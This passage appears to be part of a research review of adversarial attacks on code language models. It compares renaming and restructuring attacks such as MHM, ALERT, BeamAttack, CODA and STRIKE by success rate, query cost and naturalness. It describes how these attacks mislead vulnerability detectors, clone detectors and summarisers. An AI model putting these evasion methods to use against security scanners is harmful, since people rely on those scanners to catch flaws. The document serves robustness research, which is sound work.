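| zzq9 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 15/4 = 3.75 |

On the 1,098 edits, cross-entropy was higher for code after natural edits than after unnatural ones, the reverse of what the theory predicts, although its ranking looks sensible in this example. This happened because the score depends mostly on the original code. Across the language models that Le-Cong and colleagues tried, the correlation between the scores before and after an edit was between 0.96 and 0.99. A function full of rare technical names might score 5.00 before a harmless edit and 5.05 after it, which would make it look less natural than the line containing "zzq9".

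Le-Cong and colleagues therefore measure how much the edit changes the score, relative to where it started. If c is the original code and c′ the edited code, the relative naturalness change is

RNC = (H(c′) − H(c)) / H(c)

Renaming "buffer" to "queue" gives 0.50/1.75 = 0.29, and renaming it to "zzq9" gives 2.00/1.75 = 1.14. The harmless edit to the technical function gives only 0.01, so the three edits are now in a sensible order.

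They tested both scores by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unnatural edit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen natural one. Random guessing would give 0.5. Cross-entropy alone had an AUC between 0.40 and 0.49. The relative change had an AUC of 0.55 with a simple model that counts short sequences of tokens, 0.59 with GPT-Neo, 0.66 with BLOOM and 0.70 with the 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama. The last three are openly available language models, and only Code Llama was built specifically for code. A stronger current model might do better.

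With an AUC of 0.70, the relative change is useful but far from reliable, since it puts about three in ten pairs in the wrong order. It also couldn't separate disputed edits that leaned towards "natural" from those that leaned towards "unnatural", so it is most useful for edits on which people already agree.

Inserted code could cause another problem, because cross-entropy is an average over all the tokens. Suppose an attacker adds four very predictable tokens to the line with "buffer", and each adds 1 to the sum. The sum rises from 7 to 11, but there are now eight tokens, so the average falls from 1.75 to 1.38. The relative change is −0.21, so the line would count as more natural even though the added code is useless.

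Mu and colleagues also found that the predictability of the edited code is a poor guide to its naturalness. They compared seven existing measures with the scores of their six programmers. Perplexity, which is cross-entropy on a different scale, had an average correlation of only −0.03 with the scores, where −1 would be perfect. Measures of how similar the edited code was to the original reached about 0.44. Mu and colleagues didn't test the relative change.

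The smaller model trained to imitate GPT-4 did best, with an average correlation of 0.68. Some of that success probably came from easy cases, since nearly all of MHM's examples score 1. For ALERT's examples, this model gave the same score as the programmers 55% of the time and came within one point 94% of the time. It was trained only on renaming attacks and instructions about names, so it may not work on changes to loops or switch statements. No published work compares either this model or the relative change with human ratings of StyleTransfer's log lines, try-catch blocks or dead code.

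## Which edits mislead models most often, and at what cost?

In the main head-to-head test of the early attacks, random new names misled code models more often than natural names or restructured statements did. Du and colleagues ran this test in 2023, using five attacks and three tasks on three small models from 2020 and 2021 (CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART). MHM had the highest average success rate, at 57.83%, followed by WIR-Random (38.77%), ACCENT (36.40%), ALERT (20.32%) and StyleTransfer (12.12%). The ranking changes from task to task.

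### Five attacks on 4,000 inputs per task

WIR-Random and ACCENT are both renaming attacks. Zeng, Tan and colleagues (2022) introduced WIR-Random (WIR stands for "word importance rank") in *An Extensive Study on Pre-trained Models for Program Understanding and Generation*. The attack ranks and searches names much as ALERT's greedy search does, but uses random replacements.

Zhou et al. (2021) introduced ACCENT in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* to attack code summarisation models. It represents every name in the dataset as a vector. To replace a name, it considers the K nearest names and substitutes the one that changes the victim model's score most. According to Chen and colleagues, it instead replaces a single-letter name with another letter chosen at random. Zhou et al. set K to 5, but Du and colleagues raised it to 30 to match the other attacks and removed ACCENT's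 limit on how many names it could replace.

All three datasets contain Java code. The clone pairs come from BigCloneBench and the functions to summarise from CodeSearchNet. For vulnerability detection, Du and colleagues used the OWASP Benchmark, a set of programs written to test security scanners. Before the attacks, the victim models answered 97% to 99.5% of the vulnerability questions correctly and did almost as well on clone detection. The experiment covered more than 150,000 attacked programs and took over 100 million queries.

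An attack on a summary counts as a success when the BLEU score falls to 0. But the attacked models averaged only 15.36 to 18.75 out of 100 on unedited code, so some of their summaries may have scored 0 before any edit. Duan and colleagues excluded such summaries from their 2026 experiments so that they wouldn't count as successful attacks. Du and colleagues report skipping misclassified inputs and, when testing the renaming attacks, programs without identifiers, but they don't mention summaries that already scored 0.

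Their results do limit how much this could matter. If those summaries stayed in, every attack would have counted nearly all of them as successes. StyleTransfer had the lowest success rate against each summarisation model, at about 30% for CodeBERT, 14% for PLBART and 7% for CodeGPT, so the summaries can't have made up much more than those shares of the inputs. Including them could have inflated the summarisation figures, but it can't account for MHM's success rates of around 90%.

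| Task and victim | MHM | WIR-Random | ACCENT | ALERT | StyleTransfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 47.13% | 35.00% | 21.58% | 14.48% | 0.42% |
| Clone detection, CodeGPT | 43.90% | 35.43% | 23.55% | 6.59% | 0.27% |
| Clone detection, PLBART | 45.89% | 30.23% | 51.64% | 9.10% | 0.68% |
| Vulnerability detection, CodeBERT | 57.12% | 18.17% | 31.10% | 4.23% | 21.97% |
| Vulnerability detection, CodeGPT | 29.68% | 13.11% | 24.95% | 4.75% | 9.04% |
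| Vulnerability detection, PLBART | 25.09% | 22.23% | 35.07% | 17.28% | 25.58% |
| Summarisation, CodeBERT | 93.80% | 79.84% | 64.85% | 48.58% | 29.97% |
| Summarisation, CodeGPT | 87.11% | 52.90% | 21.17% | 23.50% | 6.71% |
| Summarisation, PLBART | 90.76% | 62.00% | 53.73% | 54.37% | 14.45% |

### What the averages hide

StyleTransfer comes last on average, but in vulnerability detection it beat ALERT against all three victim models and did about as well as MHM against PLBART. Its average is low mainly because it almost never misled a clone detector. Du and colleagues attribute this to clone detectors training on many pairs with structural differences, but that explanation is untested. One could test it directly by training a clone detector without such pairs and attacking it again.

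Summarisation also strongly affects the averages. Without it, MHM would average 41.5%, ACCENT 31.3%, WIR-Random 25.7%, StyleTransfer 9.7% and ALERT 9.4%. ACCENT then overtakes WIR-Random, and the gap between ALERT and StyleTransfer disappears. The overall averages therefore need a caveat when cited as evidence that renaming beats restructuring, because ALERT's lead over StyleTransfer comes entirely from summaries and clones.

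Du and colleagues conclude that models are less robust when generating text than when classifying code, because the five attacks had average success rates of 52.25% in summarisation, 24.39% in clone detection and 22.62% in vulnerability detection. But success meant a BLEU score of 0 in summarisation and a changed label in the other two tasks, so the higher rate doesn't show that the summarisation models understood the code less well.

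CodeGPT was the hardest model to mislead. Attacks on it had the lowest success rate in 11 of the 15 combinations of attack and task, and their success rate averaged 25.51%, compared with 37.88% for CodeBERT and 35.87% for PLBART. The paper's text mistakenly gives the last two figures as the amounts by which CodeGPT's rate was lower.

### Are random names better, or is the search better?

MHM and ALERT differ in both the names they substitute and how they search, so comparing them can't show which matters more. Comparing WIR-Random with ALERT is more informative, because their searches start in the same way and ALERT's additional genetic search should give it an advantage. Yet WIR-Random did better in all nine settings, with about a ninth of the queries. This suggests that ALERT's natural names were less misleading in these experiments.

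Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, separated the effect of the names from the effect of the search by combining different lists of names with different searches. They attacked CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on four classification tasks. When every search used names suggested by CodeBERT, MHM's search was the weakest, averaging 38.0%, compared with 45.1% for a greedy search and 49.3% for a genetic search. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' 2022 experiments, in which ALERT beat MHM-NS.

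MHM's lead in 2023 probably came from its unnatural names and the large number of attempts it was allowed. Du and colleagues gave it up to 3,000 attempts, in 100 rounds of 30 candidate names each. They suggest that unnatural names may also take a program "out of distribution", meaning that it no longer resembles the code the model learned from. Models often do badly on unfamiliar inputs, so an attack might succeed just because it makes the code strange.

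Wen and colleagues' results fit this explanation only in part. They ran the same greedy search with CodeBERT's suggestions and with random strings such as "IXSfZ":

| Task | Random strings | CodeBERT's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 50.61% | 52.07% |
| Clone detection | 3.72% | 15.16% |
| Code classification | 58.98% | 52.15% |
| Vulnerability detection | 69.41% | 61.19% |
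| Average | 45.68% | 45.14% |

Random strings almost never misled models in clone detection, so a strange name is not enough to mislead a model in every task. MHM, however, misled the clone detectors of 2023 in 44% to 47% of cases. It draws from a vocabulary of names like "qmp_async_cmd_handler", which is out of place in most functions but still has a meaning. Such a name might point the model towards a particular wrong answer, which a meaningless string is less likely to do. But the two studies also used different victim models and search limits, so the choice of names may not explain the difference.

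The one clear advantage of the random strings was that the greedy search needed only about a quarter as many queries with them as with CodeBERT's suggestions.

### Queries and minutes

The next table shows the average effort used to attack one input in Du and colleagues' experiments. The last two columns show these figures divided by the success rate, to estimate the effort per successful attack.

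| Attack | Queries per input | Minutes per input | Queries per success | Minutes per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 1,613.90 | 4.39 | 2,790 | 7.6 |
| WIR-Random | 212.98 | 0.52 | 550 | 1.3 |
| ACCENT | 159.87 | 2.75 | 440 | 7.6 |
| ALERT | 1,945.69 | 4.31 | 9,580 | 21 |
| StyleTransfer | 445.59 | 14.72 | 3,680 | 121 |

Du and colleagues say that more successful attacks generally need more queries. MHM fits this pattern, but ALERT used the most queries and had the second-lowest success rate, while WIR-Random had the second-highest success rate with very few queries. Across the five attacks' averages, the correlation between queries and success is only about 0.13. Attacks also need fewer queries on easy targets. The five attacks averaged 366 queries per input in summarisation and more than 1,000 in each of the other tasks.

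How an attack uses its queries matters more. WIR-Random and ACCENT go through the variable names only once, whereas MHM and ALERT's genetic search can revisit the same variables many times. Programs with more variables take more queries to attack because there are more names to try, but attacks also tend to succeed on them more often.

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the genetic search raised the success rate by only about four percentage points over the greedy search, and it needed 6.2 times as many queries. They recommend the greedy search to anyone who has to balance success rate against the number of queries. Sending many queries can also expose an attacker, since the company that runs the model may notice the unusual traffic.

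StyleTransfer is slow for a different reason. It sends the victim at most 500 variants but takes about two seconds for each, roughly twelve times as long as MHM takes per query. Du and colleagues attribute this to the time spent transforming the code. StyleTransfer doesn't use the victim's outputs to choose its next edit, so an attacker could avoid some of the wait by preparing all 500 variants in advance, on several computers at once, and reusing them on other victims.

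When StyleTransfer succeeded, it appears to have needed relatively few queries on average. Against CodeBERT in vulnerability detection, it averaged 397 queries per input and failed on 78.03% of inputs. If each failure used all 500 queries, failures contributed 390 queries to that average. The remaining seven came from the 21.97% of inputs on which it succeeded, or about 33 queries per success. The same calculation gives between 33 and 76 queries per success for all nine combinations of victim model and task.

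StyleTransfer usually succeeded early or not at all. If it had failed because effective variants were rare and random sampling missed them, the successes would have been spread more evenly over the 500 attempts, with an average near attempt 250. Trying 1,000 random variants instead of 500 would probably have added few successes, though a guided search might do better.

### Four scores for the quality of an edit

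Du and colleagues also measured how much each attack changed the code. They used four scores:

- **Identifier change rate** is the share of a program's identifiers that the attack replaced. For a set of programs, it is the total number of replaced identifiers divided by the total number of identifiers, so programs with many identifiers count for more.
- **Token change rate** is the share of all tokens that changed, including keywords and operators in the total.
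- **Average edit distance** counts the single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the old tokens into the new ones.
- **Average code similarity** is the cosine similarity between CodeBERT's vectors for the original and the edited code.

A good adversarial example should have low values for the first three and a high value for the last, but the first two don't depend on the new name. Suppose an attack renames `count`, which occurs three times in the Java function `countEven`. The function has four variables and 58 tokens, so any new name changes one variable in four (25%) and three tokens in 58 (5.2%). Edit distance does depend on the name. Changing "count" to "total" takes four character edits at each occurrence, or 12 in all, while changing it to "qmp_async_cmd_handler" takes 19, or 57 in all.

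Edit distance is still a poor measure of whether a name makes sense. The misspelt "extadata" is one edit from "extradata", while the more sensible "queue" is four edits from "buffer".

ALERT had the best average identifier change rate, edit distance and code similarity, and ACCENT had the best average token change rate. ALERT did better than ACCENT on the first three scores in clone and vulnerability detection, but worse in summarisation. MHM and WIR-Random had the highest success rates but the worst results on all four scores. Du and colleagues conclude that attackers face a trade-off between success and naturalness.

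It is plausible that attacks succeed less often when they accept only similar names, because they have fewer ways to succeed. But the evidence comes from only four attacks, two with random names and two with similar ones, and the drop in success rate varies a great deal. ACCENT's average success rate was only 2.4 percentage points below WIR-Random's, and it was 5.6 points higher if summarisation is left out. ACCENT also used fewer queries. An attacker who switched from WIR-Random to ACCENT would get names more similar to the originals with little or no drop in average success rate.

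StyleTransfer can't be placed in this trade-off because Du and colleagues discuss the quality scores only for the four renaming attacks. The scores would also suit structural edits poorly. Swapping a loop replaces no identifiers, so the identifier change rate would be 0 however odd the result looked. They say StyleTransfer transforms the code a limited number of times "to maintain the naturalness", but the limit of 500 applies to the number of variants and doesn't make any single variant more natural.

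### When CodeBERT judges its own suggestions

The code-similarity score is partly circular for ALERT, which already uses CodeBERT both to suggest names and to filter them by similarity. A high score shows that the filter worked but gives little independent evidence that the names are good. An attack that used sensible names would still score worse if CodeBERT placed them far from the originals.

The other three scores don't have this problem, and human raters also preferred ALERT's names to MHM's. So the ranking of those two attacks doesn't depend on CodeBERT, but the size of ALERT's advantage in code similarity may.

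The score is also hard to interpret because nearly everything gets a high value. Averaged over the attacks, it was 0.9716 for the examples that misled CodeBERT, 0.9715 for PLBART and 0.9701 for CodeGPT. Du and colleagues found CodeGPT's lower value statistically significant, and suggest that attacks need names less similar to the originals to mislead a more resistant model. But the gap between CodeBERT and CodeGPT is only 0.0015 on a scale that ends at 1. In Duan and colleagues' clone-detection tests, even an attack that borrows blocks of code from other programs scored 0.9405. A similarity of 0.97 should be reported only next to the scores of other attacks, because on its own it may suggest that the code is nearly identical.

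### Where the renamed variable appears

Some names matter more than others because of where they appear in the code. Du and colleagues tested this on CodeBERT by letting MHM and WIR-Random rename only identifiers in one type of statement, up to a limit of either one or three. In the table, "Method" means the method's name and its parameters, and the figures are MHM's success rates.

| Where the names appear | Clones, one name | Clones, three names | Vulnerabilities, one name | Vulnerabilities, three names | Summaries, one name | Summaries, three names |
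|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 11.01% | 17.90% | 11.16% | 19.81% | 61.32% | 88.81% |
| Return | 11.08% | 11.26% | 10.60% | 10.60% | 26.81% | 29.77% |
| If | 15.07% | 23.37% | 12.38% | 21.07% | 24.81% | 32.40% |
| Throw | 10.81% | 13.39% | 7.37% | 7.37% | 25.21% | 27.12% |
| Try | 13.78% | 23.89% | 8.41% | 15.24% | 22.87% | 30.77% |
| For | 16.11% | 26.05% | 10.98% | 18.40% | 26.73% | 35.14% |

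In summarisation, edits to the method's name and parameters were by far the most effective. A good method name is almost a summary, so a model given `getUserName` can produce "Gets the user name" without using the body. Replacing that name removes much of the information in the reference summary, so the 88.81% overstates how often the model made a real mistake.

It may also explain why ALERT did so much worse than MHM in summarisation. If Du and colleagues kept the two attacks' original rules on function names, MHM could change the function name, the most valuable name in the program, and ALERT couldn't.

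Renaming was most effective in `for` and `if` statements for clone detection, and in `if` statements for vulnerability detection. Du and colleagues illustrate the vulnerability result with a program that fails to check a value taken from a cookie. Programmers often write such checks as `if` statements, so a detector might give particular weight to the names in them.

Part of the pattern, however, simply reflects how many names each kind of statement contains. For return statements, allowing three changes instead of one made almost no difference in clone and vulnerability detection, probably because most contain only one name that the attack can change. For loops contain more. With one change allowed, success rates in clone detection ranged only from 10.81% to 16.11%. The rows also cover different programs, and in clone detection the for-loop row has 741 inputs while the method row has 4,000.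 Because a variable must change everywhere it occurs, renaming a loop counter may also alter an if statement inside the loop.

### BeamAttack

Du and colleagues used these results to design BeamAttack. It sorts identifiers by the type of statement they appear in and starts with the most promising type. For clone detection, the order is `for`, `if`, `try`, method, `throw`, `return` and then everything else. More promising types also get more rounds of search.

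Within each type, BeamAttack uses a beam search, which keeps several partly edited versions of the program instead of one. In each round it does the following:

1. It takes every version it has kept and every identifier it may still change.
2. CodeBERT suggests 30 names for that identifier, based on the code as it now stands.
3. BeamAttack keeps the suggestion that lowers the victim's confidence most.
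4. It compares all the new and old versions and carries the best few into the next round.

It keeps two versions for clone detection, three for vulnerability detection and five for summarisation. At the end, it revisits the names it has already replaced, in case a different choice now works better.

Beam search can find combinations that a greedy search discards, such as "queue" and "num" in the invented example with the variables "buf" and "len". A beam of two keeps one version with "data" for "buf" and another with "num" for "len". In the next round, BeamAttack searches for the best replacement for "buf" in the second version and finds "queue", which misleads the model.

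Du and colleagues compared BeamAttack with ALERT in 18 tests, using six datasets and the same three victim models. BeamAttack had the higher success rate in all 18 and used fewer queries in 15. On average, its success rate was 20.85% higher and its query count 11.98% lower. These changes are relative, so a 20% success rate would rise to about 24%. The paper's conclusion lists slightly different gains, 21.30% and 14.62%, with no explanation. BeamAttack also replaced fewer identifiers, but its average edit distance was slightly worse, at 62.57 against 60.54.

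Some of the 18 wins were very small. Against CodeBERT on the Java part of Juliet, another set of artificial security tests, BeamAttack's success rate was 0.17% and ALERT's was 0.14%, or about five successes versus four on 2,954 test programs. The gap was much larger on BigCloneBench, where the rates against CodeBERT were 22.43% and 14.48%. ALERT's success rates vary so much between datasets that their average depends heavily on which datasets the researchers choose.

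BeamAttack lost its lead over ALERT when another group ran both attacks. In Duan and colleagues' 2026 tests, ALERT averaged 17.85% to BeamAttack's 14.16% in clone detection, and 48.44% to 37.26% in summarisation. Duan and colleagues used the published code with its recommended settings, repeated each experiment three times, and took their data from BigCloneBench and CodeSearchNet, as Du and colleagues had. They replaced PLBART with CodeT5, but this doesn't explain the reversal, because ALERT also beat BeamAttack against CodeGPT in both tasks. BeamAttack's examples did stay closer to the original code, with a similarity of 98.36% in clone detection against ALERT's 96.45%.

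Wen and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the beam search itself adds little. With the same list of names and a beam of two, it averaged 46.10%, compared with 45.14% for the greedy search, and needed about 1.8 times as many queries. A genetic search, which ALERT already includes, reached 49.28%. Any advantage BeamAttack has over ALERT more likely comes from the order of the statements or the fresh suggestions in each round, but Du and colleagues didn't test these separately.

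## How do newer attacks combine renaming with restructuring?

ALERT changes only names, while StyleTransfer changes only statements, applying the same eight rules to every program. Attacks developed since 2023 change both and tailor the edits to each program. The earlier ones took their edits from other programs, and later ones had language models write them. These combined attacks succeed more often than ALERT, though most of their success still comes from renaming.

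### Borrowing from other programs

CODA, the 2023 attack by Tian and colleagues, edits a program to resemble others that have a different correct label. When it made CodeBERT misclassify a sorting function as a palindrome checker, the new names "t" and "len" and the while loops all came from a real palindrome checker. CODA takes the label that the model under attack ranks second for the target program and samples 256 programs with that label from the model's training data. It hides all the names, compares these programs with the target, and keeps the 64 most similar. It then rewrites the target's loops, branches, calculations and constants based on how often the 64 programs use each form. If three-quarters of their loops are while loops, each for loop in the target has a 75% chance of becoming one. Finally, CODA tries out names from the 64 programs, starting with those closest in meaning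 to the old names, and queries the model after each change.

Over five classification tasks, CODA's average success rate against CodeBERT was 73.04%, compared with 38.48% for ALERT, and it needed 78.58% fewer queries. The choice of programs to borrow from mattered most. The success rate fell to 30.83% when Tian and colleagues chose them at random, to 35.14% without renaming, and to 62.73% without restructuring. CODA's access to the victim's training data gives it a large advantage over ALERT. Someone attacking a commercial scanner would probably have to find a substitute for that data. CODA also needs labelled programs, so it can't attack summarisation.

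*Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* (Huang, Sun and Yan, 2025) returns to renaming and focuses on improving the search. Its attack, ITGen, represents each renamed version of a program as a string of bits and applies Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, including the failures, and predicts which untried versions are most promising. ITGen queries the victim model with those versions, updates the statistical model and repeats. On nine victim models, its average success rate was 47.98% higher than ALERT's and 69.70% higher than BeamAttack's, apparently in relative terms. When Duan and colleagues ran all three attacks on clone detectors in 2026, the gains were smaller, about 16% over ALERT and 46% over BeamAttack.

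Other attacks differ in how they decide what to edit next. *AACEGEN Attention Guided Adversarial Code Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2024) uses a model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token influences the processing of the others, to choose which parts of the code to change. HogVul, the 2026 attack by Yang, He and colleagues, switches from renaming to restructuring the best version found so far when renaming stops lowering the victim's confidence, and switches back when restructuring stalls. Its average success rate was 26.05% above that of the attacks its developers compared it with.

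### What NatGVD means by natural

Some vulnerability detectors turn a function into a graph that shows which statements control others and where each value goes. Renaming barely affects such a graph, so *NatGVD* keeps the names and restructures the code with fixed rules. It splits long assignments and conditions, converts loops, reorders comparisons and reverses if statements. The attacker sees only the label, "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", so NatGVD can't use small drops in confidence to guide its search, as ALERT does. Instead, it generates many versions of a function and submits them all.

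The paper calls code natural if it has "a reasonable chance of being produced by an average developer". This definition excludes dead code and unrelated insertions, which analysis tools could also detect. It is looser than the standard used by Le-Cong and colleagues, who compared the code before and after each edit.

The rule that reverses if statements meets NatGVD's standard, but four out of five developers said this kind of edit made the Mockito code harder to read. The rule was also the most consistently effective of NatGVD's rules and the only one that misled all five detectors when applied in a single place.

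Using all its rules and their combinations, NatGVD evaded the three detectors built on graph neural networks in 33.33% to 53.04% of cases. It evaded UniXcoder, a language model trained on syntax trees, in 13.48% of cases, and LineVul, which uses CodeBERT and no graph, in about 2%. The paper concludes that graph-based models are more susceptible to these edits. That is plausible, but UniXcoder and LineVul used a different dataset from the other three detectors, which may explain part of the gap.

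In over half of the rule-detector pairs that had any successes, applying the rule at several places in a function worked less well than applying it once.

### Language models as editors

Writing a reliable editing tool takes a lot of work, and a language model can do some of it. *AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fixed list of 19 rules but has a language model apply them. A parser finds the places where each rule could apply, the attack picks one at random, and the model rewrites the code. The attack's success rate reached 81.5% against the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2, while four older attacks, including ALERT and CODA, typically stayed below 40%. Asking a language model for equivalent code without giving it a rule was 15% to 30% less successful.

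Of the edited programs, 97.19% compiled and 91.88% passed unit tests. The rules may have caused some of the failures. One rule turns `if (c)` into a switch statement that runs the first branch only when `c` is 1. In C, any nonzero value counts as true, so the two versions behave differently when `c` is 2.

Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-SPT*, had a language model invent the rules too. They showed Gemini 2.5 Pro five Python programs at a time and asked for a transformation that would work on all of them and differ from those it had already proposed. This produced 20 new transformations with names such as "Recursive List Comprehension Flattening". Gemini then wrote 20 candidate programs to carry out each transformation. Hooda and colleagues ran each candidate on 1,000 test programs and scored it by

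R(T) = the average of A(x, T(x)) × L(x, T(x)) over the test programs x

Here, A is 1 if the edited program T(x) still passes its unit tests and 0 if it doesn't. L is the distance between the two versions according to a clone detector, from 0 (definitely clones) to 1 (definitely not clones). A candidate therefore scores 0 on any program it breaks. The best candidate becomes a tool that runs without a language model. To attack a program, Auto-SPT combines these tools in a beam search that keeps the five versions furthest from the original among those that pass the tests.

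The next table shows the average distance after ten rounds of search. A perfect detector would always give 0. The first column uses four hand-written transformations from ReCode, a 2022 benchmark, and the others use Gemini's tools.

| Clone detector | Four old kinds, by hand | Same four kinds, one tool each | Same four kinds, five tools each | 20 new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.243 | 0.514 | 0.533 | 0.947 |
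| GraphCodeBERT | 0.092 | 0.115 | 0.147 | 0.721 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.285 | 0.292 | 0.390 | 0.803 |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed | 0.067 | 0.097 | 0.194 | 0.929 |

Adding new kinds of transformation helped much more than adding tools for the old kinds. Hooda and colleagues define the diameter of a set of transformations as the largest distance between any two versions of a program that the set can produce in a given number of steps. Their measure, diversity, is the diameter of the whole set divided by its average diameter with one transformation removed. If the diameter is 0.90 and averages 0.60 with one transformation removed, the diversity is 1.5. A value of 1 means that each transformation is redundant. For the four old kinds, diversity fell quickly as tools were added, and going from 12 tools to 16 had almost no effect. The new kinds were still adding variety at 20 tools.

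Passing the unit tests is good evidence that the edited programs still work, but Auto-SPT does nothing to keep them natural. A reviewer would probably question code rewritten with the transformation "Circular Buffer State Threading with Modular Iteration".

### How STRIKE works

Duan and colleagues published STRIKE in September 2026. It uses a language model to restructure the target program, then renames its variables and functions. For most of the experiments, the language model was OpenChat-3.5, an open model from 2023. STRIKE goes through four stages and stops as soon as the victim gives a wrong answer:

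1. **Dead code.** A parser divides the program into small blocks. For each block, the language model writes ten versions with a few extra lines that look like a programmer's temporary checks but have no effect.
2. **Control structures.** The model proposes other ways to write the loops and conditions.
3. **Statement order.** The model rearranges statements that don't depend on one another. A separate check rejects any version that adds or loses a statement or moves a value's use ahead of its definition.
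4. **Names.** STRIKE replaces names using a greedy search, without the language model.

In the function `countEven`, for example, the first stage might add `boolean last = (i == limit - 1);` inside the loop. Nothing uses `last`, but the line looks less suspicious than a block that begins with `if (false)`.

In the first three stages, STRIKE discards versions that don't parse and keeps the five whose CodeBERT vectors are most similar to the original block's. It then inserts them into the full program and queries the victim with three complete programs at a time. Unlike StyleTransfer, it uses the victim's scores to guide its search. If one of the programs lowers the score, STRIKE builds the next three from it. After two batches with no improvement, it tries fewer programs at a time, and eventually it passes the best version on to the next stage.

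STRIKE takes its replacement names from other programs, whereas ALERT predicts them from the surrounding code. STRIKE samples 256 programs from the benchmark's public data, keeps the 32 least similar to the target, and collects their names. For each name in the target, it then picks the 30 closest names in this collection, so that the replacements resemble the old names but come from unfamiliar code. In each round, STRIKE tests every remaining replacement and makes the most damaging one. If none helps, it still makes the best one, because a later change may work in combination with it. It stops after two such rounds in a row.

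### Success rates and ablations

Duan and colleagues attacked CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5. The table shows averages over the three models, with similarity calculated from CodeBERT's vectors. A gap means that the attack's method or published code was unsuitable for that task.

| Attack | Clones, success | Clones, similarity | Vulnerabilities, success | Summaries, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIKE | 35.50% | 96.80% | 98.54% | 73.51% |
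| CODA | 24.55% | 94.05% | 93.32% | – |
| ITGen | 20.65% | 95.54% | – | – |
| ALERT | 17.85% | 96.45% | 63.10% | 48.44% |
| BeamAttack | 14.16% | 98.36% | – | 37.26% |

STRIKE had the highest success rate for every victim model and task, but CODA and ITGen used fewer queries in clone detection, and ALERT used fewer in vulnerability detection.

The vulnerability detection figures are less impressive than they look, because the detectors were right only 63.62% to 65.23% of the time on a yes-or-no question before the attack. Detectors that weak may have low confidence in many of their correct answers, and a small change to the code is enough to flip those answers.

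To find out which stages mattered, Duan and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are average success rates over the three tasks:

| Version of STRIKE | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.95% | 65.86% | 64.74% |
| No dead code | 67.04% | 61.38% | 58.15% |
| No new control structures | 69.76% | 58.63% | 55.76% |
| No reordering | 71.36% | 60.55% | 57.31% |
| Renaming only | 63.04% | 53.23% | 48.38% |
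| Restructuring only | 28.89% | 29.31% | 37.52% |

Renaming alone succeeded far more often than restructuring alone, as in the CODA experiments. Adding the structural stages to renaming raised the success rate by 13 to 16 percentage points. Across all victim models and tasks, the average success rate was about 43% for ALERT, 55% for STRIKE's renaming stage and 69% for the complete STRIKE attack. Nearly half of STRIKE's lead over ALERT therefore comes from a better renaming method, which doesn't use a language model.

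Using a newer language model did not consistently improve the attack's success rate. Replacing OpenChat-3.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano raised the rate against CodeGPT from 66.31% to 70.97% in summarisation but lowered it from 98.82% to 91.54% in vulnerability detection.

### Running the edited programs

A language model can break a program while rewriting it, so STRIKE also checks the final version of each program without running it. The checks confirm, for instance, that inserted lines don't assign to existing variables and that new names don't clash with old ones. Renamings passed 99.58% of the time and new control structures 92.64%. For most of the remaining control structures, the checks were inconclusive. Only programs that pass all the relevant checks count as successful attacks.

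For vulnerability detection, Duan and colleagues also checked their edits by running the programs. They describe their data as functions from the C part of Juliet, which comes with complete source files. They put each edited function back into its file, compiled it and ran it with tools that report errors such as invalid memory access. An edited vulnerable function had to fail in the same way as the original, and an edited safe function had to finish normally with the same output.

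Between 98.39% and 98.78% of the edited programs met this requirement. On the programs that could be run, STRIKE's success rate was 97.83% to 98.82% before the check, and 96.35% to 97.62% counting only attacks that left the result of the run unchanged. Broken programs therefore explain very little of STRIKE's success on this task.

The check left out the roughly 12% of programs that Duan and colleagues couldn't match to a file, compile, run or classify reliably. STRIKE's edits may have stopped some of these from compiling, in which case leaving them out makes the results look better. But even if every missing program were counted as a failed attack, the success rate would still be about 85%.

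Duan and colleagues list 21,854 functions for training and 2,732 for testing, and report an accuracy of 63.76% for CodeBERT. Tian and colleagues give the same three numbers for Devign, which contains functions from the real projects FFmpeg and QEMU. Duan and colleagues don't explain this puzzling match, so anyone who cites their execution check should mention it.

They ran no programs for clone detection or summarisation, where the data consists mostly of isolated functions. They acknowledge that similarity scores and human ratings don't establish equivalence for these tasks. The 35.50% and 73.51% figures may therefore include programs whose behaviour changed.

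### Is there still a trade-off with naturalness?

Du and colleagues had concluded that attackers must choose between success and naturalness. The clone-detection results for the four older attacks fit that conclusion. Success rates rose and similarity to the original code fell in the order BeamAttack, ALERT, ITGen, CODA. STRIKE was an exception, with the highest success rate and the second-highest similarity. In the other two tasks, its similarity was within 0.3 percentage points of ALERT's, and its success rate was at least 25 points higher.

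One likely reason is that STRIKE can make more kinds of edit. When sensible names fail, an attack that can only rename may have to use a strange one, whereas STRIKE can first try adding a harmless line or reordering two statements. But the similarity score is partly circular for STRIKE, as it is for ALERT, because STRIKE uses CodeBERT's vectors to select its structural edits.

The human ratings are more independent. Twelve programmers from outside the author team compared 330 edited programs with the originals, without knowing which attack had produced each edit, and rated naturalness and similarity from 1 to 5. STRIKE's naturalness scores clustered near the top of the scale, and its similarity scores were comparable to those of ALERT and BeamAttack. The raters agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.679, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, they saw only ten examples for each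 combination of attack, task and victim model.

CODA received lower scores on both questions, although the four raters in Tian and colleagues' study had given it roughly the same score as ALERT, about 4.5. Duan and colleagues suggest that CODA scored lower because it inserts blocks from other programs. The rules in the CODA paper copy names and coding habits but don't insert blocks, so this explanation is doubtful unless the published code works differently. In both studies, the researchers' own attack did well, which is a reason to wait for ratings from a group that has no attack of its own.

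Good ratings also don't guarantee that an edit would pass code review. A reviewer could reject STRIKE's extra lines as unnecessary, even if they look ordinary.

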